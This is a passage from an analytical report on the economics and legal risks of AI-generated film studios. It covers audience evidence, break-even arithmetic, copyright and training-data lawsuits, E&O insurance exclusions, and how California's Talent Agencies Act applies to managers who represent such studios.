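Online protest is weaker evidence about audiences than it looks. When Amazon announced in the spring of 2026 that the animator Jorge R. Gutierrez would use its AI tools on *Punky Duck*, the reaction was so fierce that he withdrew from the programme within two days. Nobody had seen the result, and most of the people attacking him may have been fellow artists. But Amazon still lost a well-known director. An AI studio with a willing audience could lose its film if the people it needs to hire can't stand the abuse.

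### Tickets and views

Box office is the best evidence of an audience because it shows that people paid, but figures for fully AI-generated features in American cinemas are only starting to appear. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is apparently the first such feature to get a major release. It is showing in a Los Angeles cinema until 10 December and goes into wide release on 22 January 2027. Inquisitr reported that some big cinema chains have said they will show it. Fable Studios, the company behind the Showrunner platform, produced the film.

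Fable's marketing suggests it expects the word "AI" to hurt the film. Edward Saatchi, the producer, is presenting it to cinemas as animation and tells sceptical owners that it is "human-made". London doesn't want to hide the use of AI, but he complained that the subject "sucks all the air out of the room". The Academy rejected the animation label in November, when it ruled the film ineligible for the animated feature Oscar. Its rules define animation as a human craft, and a human script and human voices weren't enough to qualify.

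London also brings an audience, which most AI studios lack. He made his name with science fiction shorts on the YouTube channel Gossip Goblin, and Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, reported that the film's makers hoped to draw on that channel's fans. Saatchi says London has had over a billion views, but views are free, and one fan can account for hundreds of them. If a ticket costs $12 and the cinema keeps half, the film would have to sell about 520,000 tickets to cover an assumed wage bill of $3.1 million. That number is about a third of London's 1.5 million Instagram followers. The film might also earn something from streaming later.

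The January results will be hard to interpret. The film may succeed because of London's fans or the novelty of an early AI feature, neither of which would help the next studio much. It could also fail just because people didn't want a set of gloomy vignettes. A single film's takings can't show what a conventional version would have earned. After 20 or 30 releases, a buyer could begin to compare AI films with others of similar genre, cast and marketing.

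No viewing figures for *Moses* have turned up. They would be particularly useful because a streamer could compare them with the figures for *House of David*, which had the same creator and much the same audience. Amazon presumably has them and so knows more than outsiders do about the demand for AI-assisted drama.

Some AI films offer viewers something different from conventional films, rather than a cheaper version of them. In *Whispers*, from the AI studio Pickford, the audience texts suggestions to a detective and a model generates new scenes every few minutes. At one screening, people kept texting "Taco Bell" until the detective offered a suspect a Taco Bell subscription in return for a confession. The joke may only work once, but a conventional film can't respond to its audience this way on any budget, so viewers have less reason to compare the two.

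### How far returns can fall

A cheaper film can still be a worse investment if it draws a smaller audience. Suppose a conventional film costs $40 million and returns $50 million to its maker, for a profit of $10 million, while an AI version costs $25 million. The AI version would need to return $35 million to make the same profit, which is 30% less than the conventional film returns. It would be more profitable only if its returns fell by less than that.

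| Fall in returns | AI version returns | AI version's profit | Compared with the conventional film |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $25 million | $15 million more |
| 15% | $42.5 million | $17.5 million | $7.5 million more |
| 30% | $35 million | $10 million | The same |
| 40% | $30 million | $5 million | $5 million less |
| 50% | $25 million | Nothing | $10 million less |

The largest percentage fall in returns a maker can absorb is the saving divided by what the conventional film would have returned. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed cost of the conventional film. If that film would really have cost $30 million, the saving is only $5 million and the maker can absorb a fall of just 10%. If Albert Cheng is right that Amazon can make five films for the price of one, the AI version costs $8 million and its returns could fall by 64%. Any extra legal cost of clearing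 the AI footage also reduces the saving.

Returns can fall by 30% even if the audience shrinks by less, because marketing costs stay the same. Suppose the conventional film brings in $80 million after cinemas take their share, and marketing costs $30 million, leaving the $50 million. If the AI version's audience is 20% smaller, it brings in $64 million but still costs $30 million to market. That leaves $34 million, and a profit of $9 million. In this case, the AI version loses its advantage once the audience shrinks by about 19%.

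The NRG survey doesn't show that percentage. Even if two-thirds of young people disapprove of AI characters, only a few of them may skip a given film, and older viewers may behave differently. But a 19% margin is too narrow for a buyer to ignore the survey.

A maker with a fixed amount of money can tolerate a bigger fall in returns. With $200 million, it could make five conventional films for a total profit of $50 million, or eight AI ones. Each of the eight would need a profit of only $6.25 million to match that total, so returns per film could fall by 37.5%. This assumes that the maker can find eight good scripts and that the films don't take viewers from one another.

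This all assumes that the buyer keeps the whole saving. But a legacy studio that buys a film from an AI studio saves only the difference between the conventional cost and the price it pays. If the AI studio spends $25 million and charges $32 million, the buyer saves $8 million and can afford a fall of 16%. DeSario would earn his commission by pushing that price up, and each extra $1 million would reduce the fall the buyer can afford by two percentage points.

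## Whether a buyer can own and insure what an AI studio delivers

Even a cheap film is a bad purchase if anyone can legally copy it or someone can sue over it. Before a streamer makes its final payment, its lawyers ask for proof that the seller owns every element of the film, and for insurance in case that proof is wrong. An AI studio has to provide both for images that no person drew or filmed.

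Suppose five people make a 90-minute film about a ferry captain and sell it to a streamer for $3 million. One of them adapted the script from somebody else's short story. An illustrator painted the captain, an actress voiced her and a composer wrote the score. The team generated about 9,000 clips with two video models, often starting from the illustrator's paintings, and kept 900.

### Delivering the film

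The chain of title starts with the short story. The streamer needs the author's signed permission to adapt it, and agreements that transfer the rights in the script, the paintings, the score and the editing. An ordinary film needs the same documents, and friends who have worked together for a year can easily forget to sign them. Unlike an ordinary film's shots, the 900 shots here have no cinematographer or animator who could sign an agreement. The nearest substitute is a log that records which model generated each shot, which prompts and pictures it used, and what people changed afterwards.

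The actress signs an agreement for her recordings. If the team wants to clone her voice to fix a line, it also needs her consent for the cloning, on union terms if it has signed the union's contract. Loeb & Loeb reported that a standard rider for digital replicas is becoming more common in commercials, though many people at the firm's July roundtable had not used it yet.

Extras in a filmed crowd can sign releases, but nobody can sign for the generated passengers on the ferry. A resemblance to a real person can lead to a privacy or publicity claim, according to Gilmartin (2026), who heads business affairs at AICP, a trade association for companies that make commercials.

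Each video model also comes with its maker's licence terms. Gilmartin tells companies to read the terms themselves, not just the FAQ, and to check that the maker permits commercial use and doesn't claim to own the project. This is hard for the ferry film because one founder may have tested a model on a personal account, under different terms from the company's, and the best tests may have ended up in the film. Makers also revise their terms, so the team should save the version in force when it generated each shot.

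Gilmartin advises companies to get written permission before uploading a client's scripts or storyboards, and to make sure the AI tool's maker can't train on them. If the short story's author agreed only to a film adaptation, she could reasonably object to a video company training AI on her text.

Beazley's *TV and Film E&O* describes errors and omissions (E&O) policies that the insurer writes to meet a broadcaster's or distributor's contract, so the buyer largely decides what cover the seller needs. Tokio Marine HCC (2025), another insurer, says the cover is meant to protect everything the audience sees or hears, including the title, against claims such as defamation and breach of privacy. The ferry team probably can't rely on the streamer's own policy, since the film blog SNR Films says a distributor's policy is usually there to protect the distributor.

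### What copyright protects when a model makes the pictures

Copyright in the United States requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this rule by trying to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that an AI system he had built made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, as Bomboy recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. It could still consider the human-author rule in a later case, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create* (2026).

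Thaler credited the picture entirely to the machine, so the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute. The U.S. Copyright Office had addressed that question in a January 2025 report. Copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, according to the office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). That can happen when a person's own work remains perceptible in the output, or when a person creatively arranges or modifies the output. Writing prompts isn't enough, because the office thinks users of current models don't control how the model turns their words into a picture. But people who merely use AI to assist their own work keep their copyright, as Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains.

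The office does not appear to have changed its position since. Gilmartin said after a webinar in August 2026 that the office still looks at each work separately and that no fixed amount of human input guarantees protection.

Applied to the ferry film, the office's approach would probably give these results:

| Part of the film | How the team made it | Probable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Script | A person wrote it | Full, apart from what belongs to the short story's author |
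| Voices and score | People performed and composed them | Full |
| The captain's appearance | A model animated the illustrator's paintings | Whatever remains recognisable from the paintings |
| The harbour at dawn | A model generated it from a text prompt | None |
| A storm shot that an artist partly repainted | A model generated it and a person changed it | The artist's changes |
| The choice and order of shots | A person edited them | The arrangement, but not each shot |

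In 2023, the Copyright Office registered the text of Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its pictures, but not the pictures themselves, which came from Midjourney, an AI image generator.

Directing is the hardest part to classify. When Doug Liman directs Casey Affleck in front of a grey screen, the camera records a performance that both men shaped, and copyright protects the footage even if a model later adds an Antarctic setting. A director who types "slower, and have her look at the sea" may use the same taste and judgement, but she is writing prompts, and the Copyright Office would give her much less credit as an author unless she also edits or repaints the result.

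The ferry film has enough copyright protection to stop a pirate, because anyone who uploads the whole film also copies its script, voices, music and editing. A travel company that lifts ten silent seconds of the harbour may be free to use them. That loss would matter little to the streamer if it bought the film for its subscribers to watch. Disney would be taking a bigger risk if the captain's face had come from a text prompt, because it earns money from its characters for decades. A small AI studio should therefore pay for human drawings of its main characters before it pays anyone to repaint the backgrounds.

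The contract also has to deal with the gap. Production companies normally promise that the client will own everything they deliver, and Gilmartin advises them to exclude AI-generated material from that promise. That is sensible for a commercial that runs for a few months. In a feature where every shot came from a model, the exclusion would cover most of the images, and a streamer may not accept it. As a compromise, the contract could list what people made and what models generated, and fully promise ownership of the human work only. The team needs this list anyway, because the Copyright Office expects applicants to disclose AI-generated material and leave it out of their claim.

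### The lawsuits over image and video models

Even a perfect chain of title doesn't show the streamer which films the two models were trained on. Disney and other studios sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025 and the Chinese company MiniMax on 16 September. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) calls these the first significant AI cases by major film studios. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney separately that September, and the court has since joined its case to Disney's.

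Most earlier plaintiffs focused on what AI companies copied to train their models. The studios also accuse Midjourney and MiniMax of copying films for training, but they focus more on the pictures and videos that users generate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). This is a clever choice, since a jury can compare a generated picture with a famous character without understanding how the model was trained.

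The parties in the Midjourney case are still exchanging evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reported that on 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement on Midjourney's training data. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used for its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. The studios needed more than 15 months of litigation to get this agreement, so a five-person AI studio with a subscription has little hope of finding out by asking what a model was trained on.

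Midjourney has also asked the judge to dismiss the claim that it contributed to infringement by others. It relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited the liability of internet providers such as Cox for what their customers do. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios answer that the ruling doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement. The motion was still pending in mid-October.

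Other cases are no closer to a decision:

- The suit against MiniMax was still on the list of active cases that ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that tracks AI lawsuits, published at the end of August.
- Artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The judge has moved the hearing at which he could decide the main issues without a trial to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).
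- Evox, an automotive photography company, alleges that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt trained on at least 100,000 of its car photos, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

In August 2026, ByteDance signed a pact with the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, to strengthen copyright safeguards, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). ByteDance's Seedance model had alarmed the studios in February, and the association had sent the company a letter demanding that it stop infringing. The pact is good news for AI studios that use newer versions of Seedance, but the article doesn't mention any promise by the studios to ignore footage that people generated earlier.

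### What other AI rulings suggest

Midjourney and its fellow defendants can argue that training is fair use, a copyright exception that allows some copying without permission. No ruling has turned up on whether fair use covers training a model on films. The closest appeals ruling came on 29 September 2026, when a federal court in Philadelphia ruled for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), it was the first decision of its kind by a US appeals court.

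Ross had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a search engine for lawyers. It argued that its customers never saw the summaries, but Brinsa explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) that the judges looked at what the training was for. Both companies used the summaries to help people find law. Ross could have written its training questions from free court opinions. Using the summaries was quicker, but the court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying."

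A lawyer for the studios could make much the same argument against a company that copied films to build a tool for making films. But Ross' system only found passages from existing opinions, while a video model makes new pictures, and the judges stressed they were not deciding a generative AI case. Lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The comparison seems riskier for a video model sold to film studios than for a chatbot, because the video model would compete more directly with the works it was trained on.

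Trial judges in California have ruled more favourably for AI companies, at least those that train on text. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises two of their rulings. In the first, the judge found that Anthropic's training was fair use but its library of pirated books wasn't, and the case settled. In the second, Meta won even though the judge thought that such training would usually not be fair use. Contreras attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering by the plaintiffs. The Anthropic ruling suggests that it could matter whether an AI video company bought its training films or took them from a pirate site, and its customers usually can't check which it did.

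### Footage that already exists when a court rules

Suppose the ferry team generated 300 of its 900 shots with Midjourney. A ruling that Midjourney's training was unlawful would probably not make those shots unlawful, because Midjourney did the copying during training. A film company that sued the streamer would normally have to show that the ferry film itself copied protected parts of the company's work, so shots of an original captain on an original ferry should be fairly safe.

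A ruling in Midjourney's favour wouldn't protect a shot that looks too much like somebody else's work. If a passenger in the film closely resembles a Pixar character, Disney can sue over that passenger even if Midjourney's training was fair use. So somebody has to check the film for resemblances whichever side wins. Gilmartin thinks that a prompt asking for an Andy Warhol print carries a different risk from one that names no artist, and that the team can use its records to show what it did not ask for. But the records would also include any prompt that said "like Pixar", which could count against the team.

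The claim that Midjourney contributed to infringement deserves more attention from AI studios than it seems to get. Midjourney can be liable on this claim only if someone else infringed, and that would be its users. The Hollywood studios have so far sued the company and not its customers, but proving this claim would establish that at least some of those customers infringed.

A court could also order Midjourney to withdraw a model. The ferry film would survive, as people's finished videos did when OpenAI closed Sora, but if the streamer wanted a shot changed, the team would have to match the look with another model.

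For now, who the buyer is probably matters more than any of these possible rulings. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. would be in an awkward position if they bought footage made with Midjourney while suing the company. The court has already ordered them to hand over some data about their own use of AI, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*, and evidence of such a purchase would be useful to Midjourney's lawyers. Lionsgate seems less worried. It gained a stake in Runway through their second agreement, in June 2026, while the artists' suit against Runway was under way.

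### How far licensed training data helps

Asteria and Moonvalley reportedly trained their video model, Marey, only on licensed material. If the ferry team had used nothing else, the streamer would have far less reason to worry about the training lawsuits. That depends on whether the licences explicitly allow AI training, whether the people who sold the footage owned the rights, and whether any component of Marey came from a model that somebody else trained. No independent audit of Marey's training data has turned up.

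The harbour at dawn has no more copyright protection if Marey generates it from a text prompt than if Midjourney does. Marey can also produce a captain who resembles a comic-book heroine by chance, though this is less likely if the comic was never in the training data. A user can also create a risk of infringement by uploading a picture that belongs to someone else.

Filmmakers also often want to use several models, which creates a practical difficulty. If the team used Marey for 800 shots and another model for the 100 with crowds, the streamer's lawyers must still examine those 100. They have less to check than before, but the team can't advertise the whole film as made with models trained on licensed data.

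### Indemnities from model makers

An indemnity is a promise to pay somebody else's legal costs and damages. Gilmartin recommends AI tools whose business agreements include one, and tells production companies to find out whether they can extend that protection to their clients. For the ferry film, the model maker would indemnify the team, and the team would indemnify the streamer. If the model maker's indemnity covers only its direct customer, the streamer has to rely on the team, which is five people with few assets.

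The value of an indemnity also depends on whether the maker can pay. Runway, with sales of more than $200 million a year, could pay a claim over one film. But if a court ruled that Runway's training was unlawful, many customers could bring claims at around the same time, on top of whatever Runway owed the plaintiffs. The indemnity is therefore least reliable after such a ruling, which is the event that worries buyers most.

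A maker may also refuse to pay if the user asked for a famous character or altered the output. The second condition would be awkward for the ferry team, because repainting a shot strengthens the team's claim to copyright but might cancel the indemnity. A lawyer could try to negotiate this with the maker, but a small customer may have to accept the standard terms.

Gilmartin's general rule for dividing responsibility is "you indemnify me for your stuff, and I'll indemnify you for mine." The rule works well when a streamer supplies a character or asks for a particular actor's voice, because the streamer can then guarantee the permission. It helps less with training data, which neither the streamer nor the AI studio controls.

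### Buyers' rules for suppliers

Buyers can also set rules before production starts. In 2025 Netflix published guidance asking the companies that make its films and series to report any planned use of generative AI. Netflix had few concerns about temporary material made with secure tools that didn't train on the production's data. It wanted written approval before AI output appeared in the finished work, especially for main characters and settings central to the story.

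Under such rules almost every frame of the ferry film would need approval, since the models' output is the finished work. The guidance doesn't exclude the film, but the team has to explain its methods to Netflix's lawyers early. If they say no, the team can change models before it has generated 9,000 clips. If the team finishes the film before approaching Netflix, it may get the same questions when the only remedy is to remake shots.

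Netflix's approval can't give the harbour shot a copyright or stop a photographer whose work appears in the film from suing. But the rules make surprises less likely, which matters a fair amount to a buyer.

### Insurance for AI footage

Gilmartin thinks E&O insurance should in theory cover accidental copying, whether a person or a model did it. But Gilmartin describes cover for AI as largely untested, because the prominent lawsuits have been against the companies that build models. Nobody knows how insurers will behave when claims against production companies become common.

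Some insurers now use "Absolute AI Exclusions", which remove cover for any claim that involves the use of AI, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May. Berkley has applied them to its E&O products, among others. Such an exclusion would make the ferry film's policy nearly worthless, since almost any claim about the pictures involves AI.

The same trend appears in other kinds of business insurance. In January 2026 the industry body ISO introduced a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, according to Haynes Boone's *What Every Lawyer Should Know* (2026). The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'*, warns of gaps between policies as each insurer narrows its cover separately. These documents mostly concern ordinary companies, and film insurers may be more flexible because their work is to assess content. No published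 price for insuring an AI-made feature has turned up, nor any report of an insurer paying a claim on one.

The streamer should read the policy as well as the certificate, because the founders could have a certificate even if the policy contains an absolute exclusion. Suppose a comic artist says that the captain copies her heroine, and defending the case costs $400,000. The insurer pays everything above the deductible under an ordinary policy. If the policy has an absolute exclusion, the five founders owe the full $400,000 and probably close the company, so the streamer has to defend its $3 million film by itself.

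Even a generous E&O policy doesn't cover a streamer's loss when a rival copies an unprotected shot. The insurance pays when somebody sues over the film, and here nobody has sued the streamer.

### What a manager could organise

Much of this work is more administrative than legal, and a manager could get a client to start it in the first week. Keeping the log is probably the most useful task. At two minutes per shot, recording the 900 shots the team keeps would take 30 hours spread over the production. Reconstructing the same facts a year later from 9,000 clips and several people's accounts could take weeks and might fail. Gilmartin regards prompts as trade secrets that companies shouldn't routinely deliver, so the manager could suggest that the buyer's lawyers inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

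A manager could also ask likely buyers which models they refuse, before the client subscribes to one. He could make sure that the illustrator and composer sign on time, save a copy of each model maker's terms, and introduce an insurance broker while the client can still change its methods. A manager doesn't need a law degree to do any of this, but he could seriously harm a client by carelessly telling it that a model is "safe".

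The client needs a lawyer to decide whether the contracts transfer the rights, what the team can promise it owns, and whether a doubtful shot is too close to someone else's character. The lawyer should also negotiate the indemnities and prepare the copyright registration. Only an insurer can agree to cover the film, and it will want to see the lawyer's work first.

A manager with several clients has an advantage over a studio on its own. He can use the same log and the same lawyer for all of them, and a streamer that has checked one client's documents should need less time to check the next client's. This would give a buyer a more concrete reason to take DeSario's call than his taste in AI films, but only if his clients' records are accurate.

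## What a manager may do for an AI studio, and what it can earn

A manager can keep a client's records, criticise its scripts and plan its year without a licence. But in California, anyone who procures employment for an artist needs a licence under the Talent Agencies Act, which grew out of a 1913 law on employment agencies. An AI studio wants a manager mainly to help it sell things, so whether the manager needs a licence depends largely on which of those sales count as employment.

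### Who needs a licence

The Act, as reproduced in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws Relating to Talent Agencies* (2009), defines a talent agency as any person or corporation in the business of "procuring, offering, promising, or attempting to procure employment or engagements" for artists, so even an unsuccessful attempt counts. It exempts recording contracts but not film or television work, and it explicitly includes managers among the "persons" it covers. Lawmakers last amended this definition in 1986, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1700.4* (2026).

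In *Marathon v. Blasi* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that the Act applies to what people do, whatever they call themselves, and that even one act of procurement requires a licence. The court did not define procurement. The Labor Commissioner, the state official who hears disputes under the Act, had struggled over the years to distinguish it from ordinary help with a career.

A manager who tells a founder to cut her sample from six minutes to three is giving advice, and one who asks a streamer to hire her as a director is trying to procure employment. If he introduces her to an executive at lunch and the executive offers her a job two months later, the introduction is harder to classify.

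The Act has an exception for a manager who helps a licensed agency negotiate an employment contract at the agency's request. Suppose a streamer wants the founder to direct an episode, and her agent asks the manager to join the call because he knows how long her team needs for each shot. That fits the exception well. If the manager had instead found the job himself and brought in an agent afterwards, the fit would be poor, because the exception covers only negotiation and the agency had not asked for his help. The founder would also normally pay commissions to both the manager and the agency.

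A manager could avoid the problem by getting a licence, which is cheap. Under the 2009 edition of the rules, an agency paid $25 to apply and $225 a year, and had to provide a $50,000 bond, a guarantee that insurers sell for much less than its face value. It also had to get the state's approval for its standard contract, file a schedule of its fees and keep clients' money in a trust account. It isn't known whether Collage has a licence or wants one, and nothing published suggests that it has broken the Act.

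### When the client is a company

The Act's list of artists includes actors, directors, writers, cinematographers and composers, and ends with other "persons rendering professional services" in entertainment. Whether an AI studio can be such a person is unsettled, and no ruling on one has been found.

There is a decent argument that an AI studio can be an artist under the Act. The Act defines "person" to include a company, and its list of artists includes "musical organizations", so an artist doesn't have to be an individual. Its definition of a motion picture engagement covers hiring a person "in any capacity concerned with the making of motion pictures". Read literally, that would include a legacy studio hiring five people and their company to generate a battle scene.

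However, nearly everything else on the list is a human occupation. The California Supreme Court also described the exploitation of artists by their representatives as the Act's central concern. A company with its own lawyer and 20 employees needs that protection less than a young actor does, though a company of two friends may need it just as much.

Even if a company can be an artist, the manager must procure employment or an engagement for it, and many of an AI studio's deals are neither. The likely results look like this:

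| Deal | What the client provides | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A streamer buys a finished film | Rights in an existing work | Probably not |
| An effects company licenses the client's software | Use of technology | Probably not |
| An investor puts money into the client | Shares, or part of the profits | Probably not, but other rules may |
| A legacy studio orders 40 shots for its own film | The company's services | Unsettled |
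| A legacy studio hires the founder to direct | A person's services | Probably yes |

The other rules that apply to investment are mostly securities laws. Someone who takes a percentage for finding investors may need to register as a broker, so a manager should ask a lawyer before agreeing to such a fee.

Deals often combine several rows of the table. For example, a streamer that buys an animated series may also want the founder to direct the second season, and may put both in one contract. The manager could probably sell the existing episodes lawfully while a licensed agent found and negotiated the directing job. Dividing the work this way would be easier to arrange before the first meeting than after the streamer has made an offer.

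### What a manager can lose

Working without a licence is not a crime in California, but the usual penalty is that the manager loses pay. *Marathon v. Blasi* is the leading case on how much he loses.

In 1998 the actress Rosa Blasi hired Marathon Entertainment as her manager for 15% of her earnings. She later got a lead role in the television series *Strong Medicine*. In 2001 she reduced Marathon's share to 10%, then stopped paying and said that her licensed agent would become her manager. When Marathon sued for its commission, she argued that it had procured work for her without a licence. The Labor Commissioner agreed and voided the whole contract, which left Marathon with no claim to the commission.

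The Supreme Court decided that a court may void the whole contract but doesn't have to. It can instead enforce only the lawful part, which lawyers call severance. A manager who spends 1% of his time procuring work has violated the Act, but that doesn't by itself make the other 99% illegal. If the client really hired him as an unlicensed agent, or if the two kinds of work can't be separated, a court may still void everything. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether Blasi owed any money.

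Suppose a manager is due $30,000 for selling a client studio's film and $10,000 for unlawfully getting the studio's founder a directing job. If the studio refuses to pay either fee, he will probably lose the $10,000. He may still collect the $30,000, but a court could decide that the two deals belonged together and deny him both fees. Neither side can be very confident of the outcome, because it depends on the facts and on what the judge thinks is fair.

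These claims are subject to a one-year limit. The actor Kenneth McBride fired his manager, Samuel Maydew, in 2021 or 2022, and in November 2024 he asked the state to make Maydew return his commissions. The California Labor Commissioner's *Determination of Controversy* (2026) rejected the request because McBride had made no payments in the year before he filed it. The limit doesn't apply when an artist raises the violation as a defence, so a manager who sues over an old unpaid commission may have to answer for work he procured years earlier.

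McBride also argued that the Act made the card agreement void. The Commissioner found that the agreement was separate from the management contract, partly because McBride kept using the card for months after he fired Maydew. A firm that represents an AI studio might therefore benefit from signing one contract with the studio for film sales and another with its founder for career advice. This is only an inference from an unusual case, and a court would look at what the manager did under each contract.

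The court in *Marathon* had reservations about the law it applied, noting that the penalty may fall hardest on the managers who do most for their clients, because a client who becomes successful can then refuse to pay. Both sides thought lawmakers might usefully revisit the Act, but the 1986 definition still stands. Managers have also challenged the licensing rules in federal court and lost on appeal, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *California Talent Agencies Act Isn't “Vague”* (2017).

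### A lawsuit by a rival

Until recently, managers mainly had to worry about complaints from their own clients. CAA (2024), however, filed a complaint against Range Media Partners, a management firm that former CAA agents helped found in 2020. CAA called Range "an unlicensed talent agency built on deceit" and accused its founders of taking confidential information. Complete Music Update (2025) reported CAA's claim that Range called itself a management firm partly to avoid the rules for agencies.

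Range replied that the Labor Commissioner should decide questions about the Act. In 2025 Judge Mark Young disagreed, because the Commissioner hears disputes between artists and their representatives, not between competitors. He let CAA's claim under the Act continue but dismissed several of its other claims, allowing it to refile some, according to TheWrap's *Range Temporarily Off the Hook for Stealing CAA’s Trade Secrets*. Range's lawyers said CAA wanted to force artists "into a system CAA controls".

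Rad, writing for Loyola Law School's entertainment law review, called the licensing claim unorthodox and thought it could stop Range's core business indefinitely. CAA has since lost a related arbitration against the founders, according to *Power Plays and Payouts*, an early 2026 newsletter from the law firm Chase Lawyers. No final decision on the licensing claim has turned up.

If CAA wins, an agency could sue a management firm even when all of the firm's clients are happy. This would matter to any firm run by a former agent, including Collage, but the agency would still have to prove unlicensed procurement. Proving that should be harder when the defendant sells finished films for companies than when it finds roles for actors.

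### What a manager may own

The main reason to be a manager rather than an agent is that a manager can own part of what he sells, though the licensing rules seem to favor being an agent.

Agents work under union rules as well as the Act. When the court decided *Marathon*, those rules typically limited an agent's commission to 10% and barred agents from producing a client's work for a fee. The court thought these limits gave agents a reason to take many clients with proven records and offer each of them less. Managers have no such limits, so they tend to charge more, sometimes produce the client's work, and take fewer and riskier clients, which would include a five-person AI studio with one good sample.

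The Writers Guild restricted agencies further after 2019, when it told its members to fire agents who wouldn't accept new rules. It objected mainly to packaging fees. An agency that brought together, say, the writer, director and star of a series could collect a fee from the studio instead of commissions from its clients. The writers thought this gave the agency a reason to put its fee ahead of their pay. By early 2021 the largest agencies had agreed to stop taking packaging fees after June 2022 and to own no more than 20% of a production company.

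An AI studio that makes its own films is presumably a production company, so an agency bound by these terms couldn't take a 30% stake in one, but a management firm that hasn't signed them can. The firm can also produce the client's series and collect a fee from the buyer, which is close to what the guild stopped agencies from doing. The writers' objection to that practice applies almost equally to the manager's fee, so this freedom helps the manager but isn't always good for the client.

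Combining management and ownership is common. Music Business Worldwide's *Artists First launches Music Division led by Carmen Murray* describes Artists First as both a management and a production company. An example involving AI comes from music rather than film. Romel Murphy manages Xania Monet, an AI musician created by Telisha Jones, and has started a joint-venture label that also offers management and consulting, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Xania Monet manager launches ‘multi-million-dollar’ JV with Create Music Group*.

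The manager's advantage is limited because agencies can still invest in other businesses. In June 2026, CAA and an investment firm launched a $250 million holding company to back online creators' businesses (MediaPost, *CAA, Integrated Media Launch $250M Creator Economy Holding Company*, 2026). If AI studios become valuable, a small management firm may have to compete with investors of that size for a stake.

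### Commission, retainer, producing fee and equity

Collage's terms are not known. A manager for AI studios could be paid in four main ways, and each gives the manager a reason to act against the client's interests.

**Commission** is the simplest arrangement, since the client pays only when money comes in. But the manager gains little by holding out for better terms. Suppose he could sell a film for $3 million today or $3.2 million after four more months of work. At a 10% commission, waiting would earn him an extra $20,000 and the client an extra $180,000, so he might prefer to spend those months selling something else.

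A company's commission also depends on whether the percentage applies to the sale price or to what remains after production costs. An actress who earns $200,000 keeps most of it after commission, but an AI studio has to pay its artists and buy computing. If a film costs $2.4 million to make and sells for $3 million, 10% of the price is $300,000, which is half of what remains after costs. Ten percent of the remainder is only $60,000. A founder who negotiates the rate down from 15% to 10% but agrees to pay it on the whole price has probably made a bad deal.

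**A retainer**, a fixed monthly fee, gives the manager a steady income. Ten clients paying $5,000 a month would bring in $600,000 a year. He could then spend time on a client's records or advise it to wait a year before selling. But he earns the same if he does very little, and he has a reason to keep clients whose work he doesn't expect to sell.

California also has a separate law on "advance-fee" talent services. Public.law's *Labor Code section 1702.1* defines these services to include charging artists for coaching and promotional material. The law also covers charging a fee to manage the development of an artist's career (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). Its definition of artists includes people who work in entertainment "technologies" (Justia, *Labor Code Section 1701*, 2010), so the wording is more modern than that of the Talent Agencies Act. A company that pays for business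 advice may fall outside this law, but a manager would need legal advice before charging a founder a monthly fee.

A legacy studio could pay the retainer instead, in return for early news of promising AI studios. That would suit a firm that wants to be a bridge, but the manager would then be working for both the buyer and the seller. *Why talent agents ... should be mindful of California's Talent Agencies Act* (Takahashi, 2026) describes the same problem in video games, where lawyers say agents routinely represent both a brand and the players it wants to sponsor. Takahashi says the history of the Act shows that a single agent shouldn't do this. The Act also bars a licensed agency from splitting its fees with an employer. Even if that rule doesn't cover a manager, his client would want to know who else was paying him.

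**A producing fee** comes from the film's budget, so the client may not notice the cost. Suppose the buyer offers $3 million in total and the manager asks for $150,000 of it as a producer. The client has $150,000 less to make the film, and the manager has negotiated his own pay with the buyer he was supposed to bargain against. He might also turn down a buyer that has its own producers and doesn't want him. Managers often waive their commission on films they produce, which prevents double payment but not the other conflicts.

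**Equity**, a share in the client's company, pays off if the company becomes valuable. It gives the manager a reason to care about which rights the client keeps, because those rights make the company worth more. It could also lead the manager to push for a sale when the founder would rather stay independent and make films.

Equity is also slow and risky. If only four of about 100 AI studios succeed, in line with The Media Brain's prediction, a manager who picked ten clients at random would have roughly a one in three chance of representing at least one of the four. DeSario presumably chooses better than randomly. But even if one client sold for $20 million, a 5% stake would bring in $1 million, and he might wait years for it.

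### How many films pay for an office

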